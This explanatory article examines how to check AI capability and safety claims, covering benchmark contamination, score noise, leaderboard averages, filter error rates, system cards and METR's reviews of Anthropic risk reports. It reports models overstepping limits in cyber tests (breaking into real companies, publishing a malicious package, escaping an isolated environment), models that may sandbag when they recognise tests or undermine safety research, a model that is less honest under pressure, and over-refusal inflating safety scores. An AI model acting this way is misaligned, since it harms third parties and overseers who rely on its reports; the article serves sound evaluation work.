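OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than the launch post. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his hedged suggestion that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

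Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support some impressive claims. In the adapter, at maximum reasoning, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize drew that baseline from about 500 members of the public and counted only those who completed each level, so people who gave up did not inflate Astra's result. But the games have fixed rules and clear endings, and ARC Prize stated that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

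Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, an AGI would have to work largely on its own and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value, so tests of office work are more relevant evidence than puzzle games. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on one such test, Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on another, AutomationBench. A reader would also need to know how people do on the same tasks to judge whether Astra meets this definition.

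### Tries, training data and testers

The programmer Simon Willison reports that Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in a test of reverse engineering (working out how a program works from its compiled form) "within four attempts". If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with a 70% chance of success on each attempt would get the same result, but it would solve only about 24% of the tasks on all four attempts.

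The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the claim. Someone trying to break into a computer can often fail three times and succeed on the fourth, so the success rate within four attempts is a reasonable measure of that danger. A nurse who asks a chatbot for a drug dose needs the first answer to be right and may not notice if it isn't. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind benchmark that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. A reviewer should check that a claim such as "reliably answers" is based on this kind of test.

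Scores can also be too high because the model saw the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. Researchers can add to the problem unintentionally. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit of 255 studies that tested ChatGPT. The audit found that the researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark items to the models within a year.

Developers can check whether a model has memorised test questions by using newer ones. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that exposure to old flaws might have affected the result, and built a version using flaws from June to August 2026. Reviewers with access to a model can reword the questions instead. A large drop in the score suggests that the model had memorised the originals, though it may only be sensitive to wording.

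Keeping a benchmark's exact questions secret may not be enough to prevent contamination. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks in model cards in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the benchmarks' own annual report, concluded that the models' reasoning still depended on the knowledge they already had, which created new forms of contamination. A model trained on many similar puzzles could have an advantage on puzzles it has never seen.

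The reviewer then finds out who ran the test, who paid for it and who chose which results to publicise. OpenAI ran ExploitBench itself, while ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3, which makes the ARC-AGI-3 result more independent. But OpenAI still chose which of ARC Prize's two scores to put at the top of its post. ARC Prize published the cost of each run, about $19,000 for the 99.9% and $26,000 for the 62.7%, but not who paid. For some claims, such as how much a model speeds up its developer's own research, nearly all the evidence is private.

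### How much a score can move

Fortune compared archived copies of the Astra launch post and found that OpenAI had changed several figures after publication (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026). One was the hallucination rate, the share of answers containing invented information, which the first copy gave as 4.2% and which stayed unchanged for at least 48 minutes. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points" depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance users would get.

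Two runs of the same test rarely give identical results, so a developer can plausibly attribute a reviewer's different result to noise. But that noise also weakens some of the developer's own claims. If scores vary by a few points between runs, a reported hallucination rate of 4.2% might reflect a true rate of 2% or 7%, and a lead of one or two points over a rival means very little. If a company reruns only the tests with disappointing results, its published scores will drift upwards even if it conducts every run honestly. A reviewer should therefore ask which tests the company reran and whether it had a rule for doing so.

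Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and a reviewer can estimate it with a calculator. Suppose one model gets 82% on 500 questions and another gets 80% on a different 500 of the same kind. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points in the second model's favour to 7 points in the first's. If both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question usually gives a narrower range. Neither calculation covers differences in setup, which made a 37-point difference on ARC-AGI-3.

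### Leading on average

AI researchers often describe a new model as "state of the art", meaning better than everything before it. The phrase appears in more than 30% of abstracts at some major conferences. The usual evidence is the highest average score across a set of tasks, but a system with the highest average can still do worse than others on some of those tasks.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
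|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| Y | 71 | 72 | 73 | 74 | 75 | 73 |

X has the higher average score, but Y scores higher on four of the five tasks. Many people who read "X is state of the art" would choose X for task 4, where Y does better.

Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, measured how common this problem is on ten public leaderboards as of the end of 2025. The leaderboards covered language, vision, speech, video, tabular data and forecasting. On each one, Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models, or all 14 where there were fewer than 20, and checked whether the model with the better average had three other properties that readers tend to assume.

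| Test | Mark the leader had to exceed | X against Y | Pairs that failed, lowest to highest leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size: the average lead divided by how much the lead varies between tasks | 0.2 | 0.16 | 3% to 55% |
| Win rate: the share of tasks on which the leader does better | 60% | 20% | 21% to 60% |
| Breakdown point: the smallest share of tasks whose removal would end the lead | 20% | 20% | 32% to 75% |

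X fails all three. Removing task 1 is enough to put Y ahead, with an average of 73.5 against 70.

Oh found that more than half of the 1,702 pairs failed at least one test, or about 52% when calculated from the reported rates. The failure rate varies by field, from 39% on a leaderboard for MMLU, a broad knowledge test of language models, to 75% on one for forecasting. On four of the ten leaderboards, including both general ones for language models, most pairs passed every test.

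A model needs to fail only one of three tests to count, which makes a high rate more likely. But Oh answers that the pass marks are lenient, and that varying any one of them on the MMLU leaderboard never brought the rate below 30%. The choice of pairs also matters, since few people care whether the 14th model really beats the 15th. On MMLU, the problem was worst among the top ten models, where developers are most likely to claim that their model is better. The first and second models differed by less than a tenth of a percent.

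Adding tasks did not help much. Oh repeated the MMLU analysis with as few as 7 of its 57 subjects and got similar failure rates, probably because the subjects are too alike to provide independent evidence. The scoring formula made a bigger difference. On the same forecasting data, 62% of pairs failed with the average error and 75% with squared errors, which give more weight to a few large misses.

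Many buyers care only about a model's average benchmark score, and Oh accepts that it helps them find good models. The average is the right number for a company whose work is spread across tasks in the same proportions as the benchmark. But a school that picks a chemistry tutor by its overall MMLU score may find that the model is weak at chemistry.

Oh's 52% describes leaderboards, not the sentences people wrote about them, so it is not the share of state-of-the-art claims that are overstated. Either way, authors can fix the problem without new experiments, because they already have the scores for each task. They could write, for example, "X ranks first on average, with a 24-point lead on one task, and Y does better on the other four."

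### Old models and claims about "AI"

Academic papers can understate what AI can do by testing a weak or old model and drawing a conclusion about AI as a whole. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They found 18,574 and used a language model to extract the details, mostly from titles and abstracts. They rated the tested models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150.

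In the median paper, the strongest model tested scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same index. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Even in 2026, 185 of 3,868 papers tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, counting an unexplained "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5.

The size of the lag is uncertain because few papers gave the date of the test. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median lag was 3.52 points. Under other assumptions about the delay, the overall figure ranged from 3.83 to 14.84. Researchers lag behind the newest models in every version of the calculation, but the study's description of the median paper as "almost a generation behind" depends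 on the 180-day assumption.

An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts (plausible range 47.3% to 57.9%) contained conclusions about AI or language models in general. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical paper in which researchers test GPT-4o mini with a bare prompt and no web search, and conclude that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". In their example, a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it cannot know that the researchers tested a small, cheap model without tools.

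A paper that draws a conclusion about AI in general from a model weaker than the best available may or may not underrate AI. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests on newer models, and they caution that how far a tested model trails the best one does not measure how far a paper's conclusion is from the truth. A general conclusion can also overrate AI, as when researchers find that one model diagnoses well and write that "AI" does. Models in papers with negative conclusions trailed the best model by 0.29 points less than models in papers with positive ones. That difference is well within chance, so there is no sign here that critics pick weak models to get bad results.

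Readers often can't correct for the lag. Of the full-text papers on models that could reason at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that feature was on. To show how much such choices might matter, Gringras and Salahshoor started from a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worked through nine downgrades to the model and its setup, ending at about 10%. They took only three of the steps from direct comparisons on the benchmark, and each of those also involved an older model, so the result is an illustration rather than an estimate.

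When a product page cites research on what "AI" can or cannot do, the reviewer should look up which model was tested, with what settings and when, and judge the claim as if the page had stated those details. An old result may still be the most relevant one. For a hospital whose software runs on GPT-4o mini, a test of that model matters more than what Astra can do.

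## Testing claims that a system is safe

If a model breaks into a computer once during testing, the tester has shown that it can. Showing that it never will is much harder, because the tester would have to rule out success with every possible target, prompt and user. Most safety claims are of this harder kind. For example, a developer's promise that a chatbot will not help a poisoner, or that an agent will not delete a customer's files, covers conditions that nobody has tested.

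OpenAI, in *How we measure alignment*, acknowledges that it cannot test a model in every situation it might encounter. The company relies on fixed tests for known faults, records of real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make the model misbehave. Fixed tests cover only faults somebody has already thought of. A rare failure may not appear in real use for a long time, and monitoring software may miss it when it does. OpenAI also watches how its own staff use its models, but their work may have little in common with the work of a bank or a school.

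When a developer argues that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm, the conclusion can depend on how many attempts the model gets in the capability test. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then later recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anyone who took the first score as evidence of safety would have underestimated what the model could do with several attempts.

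### "We found no failures", "failures are rare" and "it is safe"

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading a safety test as scientists read a paper in a journal club, asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Suppose biologists find less of a protein in treated cells and report that the treatment suppresses its production. The cells might instead be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. A safety test can leave a similar gap between the result and the claim, and the size of the gap depends on how strongly the developer words the claim.

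| Wording | What the developer asserts | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no failures." | A particular search came up empty. | A record of what staff tested and how often, and a reason to think the search would have caught a failure |
| "Failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000." | The failure rate is below a limit under stated conditions. | Enough tests drawn from those conditions, and an estimate of how many failures the graders miss |
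| "It is safe." | The system will cause no unacceptable harm in any use a reader would expect. | Evidence on every serious kind of harm, including deliberate misuse, a definition of "unacceptable", and an argument about the conditions nobody tested |

Anthropic used the two weaker forms in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It wrote that its monitoring "did not find any instances" of overtly malicious actions or of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and that some unwanted actions occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (a completion is one model response). Both statements are suitably narrow, but the second still allows up to 100 such actions per million responses, plus any that the monitors missed. A reseller who shortened the first to "Mythos 5.1 never sandbags" would be making a much stronger claim on the same evidence.

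A test that finds no problem is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have caught a problem that existed. Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, makes this point about the assessments that developers run before release to look for misalignment. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden tendency to sabotage its users' work. If the assessment catches such tendencies nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches them only two times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%. In both cases the developer could truthfully write "we found no signs of sabotage".

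Safety claims are harder to test when models notice they are being tested. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test might underperform to improve its chances of release or to get less monitoring. But test awareness does not always make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was more reliable for comparing the models' safety than for estimating their failure rates.

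### How much a clean result proves

Passing 300 tests without a failure does not justify a developer's claim that a system never fails. A system that fails on 1% of requests has a 99% chance of passing any one test and about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300.

If a system passes all of n tests, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from finding the failure rate p at which the system would pass every test only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn is about 3.

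| Tests, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The rule gives an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower or even zero. It also assumes that the tests are independent and that testers drew them at random from the requests the claim covers. If staff wrote ten questions and reworded each one 30 times, the resulting 300 tests would give much less evidence than 300 separate questions.

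A large total number of tests can also hide how few cover each kind of harm. A developer that tests 20 kinds of harm with 15 prompts each has run 300 tests, and passing all of them supports a failure rate below about 1% for that mixture of prompts. For any single kind of harm, such as advice on making poisons, a failure rate of up to 18% is still plausible after 15 passes. A reviewer should check how many tests cover each kind of harm that the developer names.

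### What the filter's 99.2% leaves out

In the README for the invented chatbot filter, the maintainers claim that it "blocks 99.2% of harmful requests". In their log, version 1.0 blocked 496 of 500 harmful prompts in English. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 98.0% to 99.7% for that rate. So even if customers send the same sort of prompts as the testers did, the filter may let through 3 to 20 of every thousand harmful requests.

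The maintainers give no false-positive rate, so a customer cannot tell how many harmless messages the filter blocks. If the rate were 3% and a chatbot received a million messages, one in a thousand of them harmful, the filter would block about 30,000 harmless messages.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 992 | 29,970 |
| Let through | 8 | 969,030 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

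About 8 harmful requests get through, or 3 to 20 using the ends of the interval. The filter also blocks 29,970 harmless requests, so only about 1 in 31 of the 30,962 requests it blocks is harmful. A company that suspended every user whose message it blocked would mostly suspend innocent people, and it could not learn this from the README.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the filter would block 999 of 999,000 harmless requests, and about half of the blocked requests would be harmful. The unpublished false-positive rate can matter more to a customer than the published detection rate. It also matters for judging the filter's quality, because a filter that blocked every message would catch every harmful request.

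The interval covers only random variation in which 500 prompts the maintainers used. It does not cover other languages, changes since version 1.0, or repeated attempts. If each reworded request had an independent 0.8% chance of getting through, someone who sent 100 of them would have about a 55% chance of at least one getting through. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so their chances are probably better. Defences that their developers reported as near-perfect have repeatedly failed under stronger independent testing.

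Some developers publish both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger automatic checker flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

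The 78% is a share of what the other checker found. Those findings are probably incomplete, since Zhang and colleagues report that their method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. A product page that read "Claude detects 78% of misuse" would therefore overstate the result. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, only about 1 flag in 14 would be correct. That error rate is tolerable when a flag sends a conversation to a human reviewer, but it would be a serious fault if a flag cut the user off.

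### Why refusal rates mislead

Developers often measure safety by counting how many harmful requests a model refuses. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic advises developers on designing, running and reporting better tests. It admits that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model "scored better on a set of evals [tests] someone built". It defines a safety test as one that measures a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be. It adds that a request may be dangerous even if the user means no harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug.

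Refusing a request can be harmful. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. The model would get an excellent refusal score but leave people in crisis without support or directions to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants a model to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that could enable an attack. A test that counts only refusals would mark that response as a failure.

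Refusal scores also favor models that refuse too much. Suppose testers send two models the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. One model refuses 99 of the harmful requests and 40 of the harmless ones, while the other refuses 96 harmful and 2 harmless. The first scores better on harmful requests, but a hospital or a school would probably find it useless. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both harmful compliance and needless refusals. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index based on the same idea. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks.

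Tests that ask single questions can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they amount to a request for help targeting vulnerable people.

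Anthropic has one AI model play the user, so that the user's messages can respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails a conversation if any of its responses is inappropriate. If a model gives a bad response 1% of the time and its errors are independent, about 10% of its ten-response conversations contain at least one. A developer could report either "99% safe" or "90% safe" from the same test, so a reviewer needs to know whether the percentage refers to responses or conversations.

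Most developers now use language models to grade these tests. Anthropic warns, according to Business Standard, that a grader may pass a response because it includes a warning, even if it also contains harmful information. The grader may also favour long answers or models from its own developer. Missed failures raise the upper bound given by the rule of three. If a grader catches only three-quarters of failures, 300 tests with no recorded failure give an upper bound of about 1.3% on the true failure rate, instead of 1%. Anthropic recommends checking graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and recording the test setup so that others can repeat it.

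Anthropic also separates tests that observe how a model behaves from tests that show what changed its behaviour. A developer that claims "our new safeguard cut harmful answers by half" needs to compare the same model with and without the safeguard. Comparing last year's product with this year's would mix the safeguard's effect with that of every other change to the model.

Some developers would report lower scores if they followed this advice, which is a reason to take it seriously even though it comes from a company that tests its own models. Reviewers can judge developers' system cards by it, including Anthropic's, although it isn't binding.

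### Declines beneath a reassuring headline

Simula examined Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which preceded the 5.1 models, and compared it with four older Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula did not test the models.

Simula found that several safety results had got worse. In tests that Anthropic reported in the card, the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, which Simula explains as working against attempts to test the model's behaviour. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also less effective at stopping prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, and the model handled self-harm risks less well than before. Simula criticises Anthropic for reporting all this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and calls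 it the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

A reviewer who checks a card one sentence at a time could miss a summary that overstates the results, because each result may be accurate and earn the verdict "supported". The reviewer should therefore list the summary as a separate claim and compare it with both the average and the worst results in the body of the card.

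Anthropic could argue that a short summary of a long document has to generalise, and that a reassuring summary is fair if most results improved or the declines were small. Rises from 0.1% to 0.7% and from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold, but only the second would make most customers reconsider. Readers therefore need the underlying rates to judge whether the summary was misleading or merely brief.

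Simula also found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It judged that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google do about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that leaked into training data, although Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details of those leaks.

Simula also criticised a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. Anthropic has since changed what appears to be the same safeguard. Anthropic records in the change log of a revised card that its safeguard on the development of advanced language models now switches to an Opus model and no longer differs in nature from Fable 5's other safeguards. This change partly answers the objection, whether or not Simula's criticism prompted it.

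The later card for the 5.1 models is also more direct about at least one decline. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", explaining that it more often follows a business's instructions to assert things it knows to be false. A customer can act on this disclosure, for example by testing how the model responds to a sales script that contains a false statement.

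### Test conditions that were not as described

Developers also make claims about how they ran a test, such as "offline", "isolated" or "with safeguards on". Reviewers seldom question these descriptions, which can be wrong even when the developer believes them.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they search a simulated network for a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the exercises.

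In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

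Anthropic found these incidents by searching old records after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's claim of "no internet access" was false from the start, whereas OpenAI's environment was isolated until its models found a previously unknown software flaw and got out.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents, the number in the headline of Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). In a follow-up assessment in September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including one with a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records, using software to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases of similar severity.

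"We identified three incidents" was true in July, but it would have been false to say that only three had occurred. The larger search is much stronger evidence, but it still depends on the software and Claude recognising break-ins. Dividing the number of bad runs by 141,006 doesn't give the chance that a model connected to the internet will attack a real company, because that total counts runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and in many of them Claude may never have found a way out.

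Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it wrote that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. In September it said it should not have made "such strong claims" from the models' written reasoning alone. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident while changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

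In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as grounds for "cautious optimism", while noting that three incidents were too few to compare models properly. When researchers reran that model, it continued the attack in most cases, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the new exercise is a simulation and the models' output identifies it as one before they act.

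Anthropic also used the incidents to test its monitors on known failures. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Separate monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. When a developer writes that its monitoring found nothing, a reviewer should ask whether it has tested the monitors on cases like this one. Anthropic has also given the evaluator METR access to investigate the incidents.

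*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on AI testing and regulation, argues that developers who use tests to support a safety case should state the assumptions behind the tests and justify each one. To justify the assumption that a test machine is offline, a developer could provide a record of someone trying to connect from inside the machine before the test, along with logs of its network traffic during the run. Anthropic says that checking every internet route and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. If a developer provides only the prompt it gave the model, the reviewer can confirm what the model was told but not that the machine was offline.

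## Outside reviews with access to the developer's own data

When a developer writes that a test machine was offline, only people inside the company can check the network logs. Much of the other evidence behind risk reports is also private. It consists of staff surveys, chat messages, training records and scores for unreleased models, and a reviewer who has only the published documents must report that claims based on it cannot be checked. Some developers now let a few outside reviewers see part of this material, usually on condition that the developer can remove confidential details from what the reviewers publish.

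The best-documented cases involve METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. Twice in 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with automated research and development. The concern is that AI systems could do so much of the research that dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, arrive too fast for anyone to manage. Both times METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low but found fault with the company's argument.

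### How METR rates a claim

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examines the February 2026 report, uses three dimensions to rate five claims that Anthropic's argument depends on. Adequacy of information covers whether the developer explains its evidence clearly or leaves ambiguities it could easily clear up by sharing more. Analytical rigor covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is realistic about how strong the evidence is. Agreement with the claim is METR's own opinion, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

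METR uses three grades for information and rigor. "Sufficient" means that it found no problem, or only minor ones unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion. A "significant issue" creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the key conclusion. A "critical issue" is serious enough that METR disagrees with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in this report.

| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
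|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields. | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now. | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe through automated R&D is very low. | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every AI developer had similar models and practices. | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
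| If Anthropic becomes less confident, it will need to write fuller reports. | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

The agreement column addresses whether the claim is true, which the verdict "overstated" leaves open. METR can therefore tell Anthropic that its argument is weak but its conclusion is probably right.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February report argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. The company's tests of autonomous work could no longer show this, because its models had reached the top of most of them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

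The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR called this a significant issue because the answers left the probability anywhere from 0% to 50%. It suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting employees enter any percentage.

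Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card and said it had contacted the five again. According to Anthropic, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or took a more pessimistic view on reflection. Anthropic wrote in the risk report that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a no. So 11 people chose the lowest answer unprompted, four moved to it after a conversation, and one never gave a direct answer. METR considered Anthropic's sentence inaccurate and proposed a replacement that reported the 15 answers separately from the missing one.

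The follow-up was flawed because Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers implied more risk, so corrections could only lower the apparent risk. If some of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, the follow-up would have missed it. METR added that staff may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It rated this a minor issue because it saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had received only summaries of the conversations.

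The survey's wording also encouraged low answers. Anthropic called it the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the company's AI Safety Level 4, and told staff at the start that the survey was a main input in deciding whether that level applied. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that Anthropic did not expect to see within three months. METR doubted that staff could judge these matters accurately under any wording, because its controlled trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's reports of how AI affects their own work.

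An outsider could have learned about the five people who changed their minds by comparing the risk report with the system card. But Anthropic gave only METR the material that showed the missing answer, the survey's title, the leading table heading, and the word "modest" in the survey question. Anthropic left that word out of the risk report, which made staff seem to have ruled out more than they had. METR counted this as a slight overstatement.

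METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research in the months since its release. That is good evidence about the model, but it doesn't support Anthropic's original reasoning, since the company had released the model before those months of public use.

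METR published two versions of the review in May 2026. One covers the risk report as it stood on April 27, and the other assumes that Anthropic would make the corrections it had been discussing. Anthropic could fix the miscounted answer and the missing word by editing two passages, and in the second version METR dropped its complaint about how the evidence was presented. The complaints about rigor remain, because rewording the report would not give the survey a finer scale or more respondents.

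METR also found two gaps in the argument, and a better survey would not have closed either. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that a model would automate AI research before it became dangerous in a field such as biology. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it. Anthropic had also considered only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if people chose the direction and AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

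### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August 2026 this partial speed-up had become the main question. Anthropic wrote in that month's risk report that help from AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explained that the comparison was with how fast the research would move without AI. The factor matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's policy. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the threshold is the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

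METR read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's central estimate in that version as just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, a number Rodriguez also gives. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

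Anthropic could defend its public sentence, because 1.97 is less than 2 and the company had reasons to think the true figure was lower. But a reader could not have told from "not yet by a factor of 2" whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, or that the authors thought a factor of 2 was plausible. The claim was therefore stated too firmly, and it made Anthropic look further from a safety threshold than the company believed it might be.

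METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' work. She wrote that, by her reading, Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" already looked crossed.

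### How METR measured the speed-up

Alongside the review, METR published a longer study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Between August 12 and October 29, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models.

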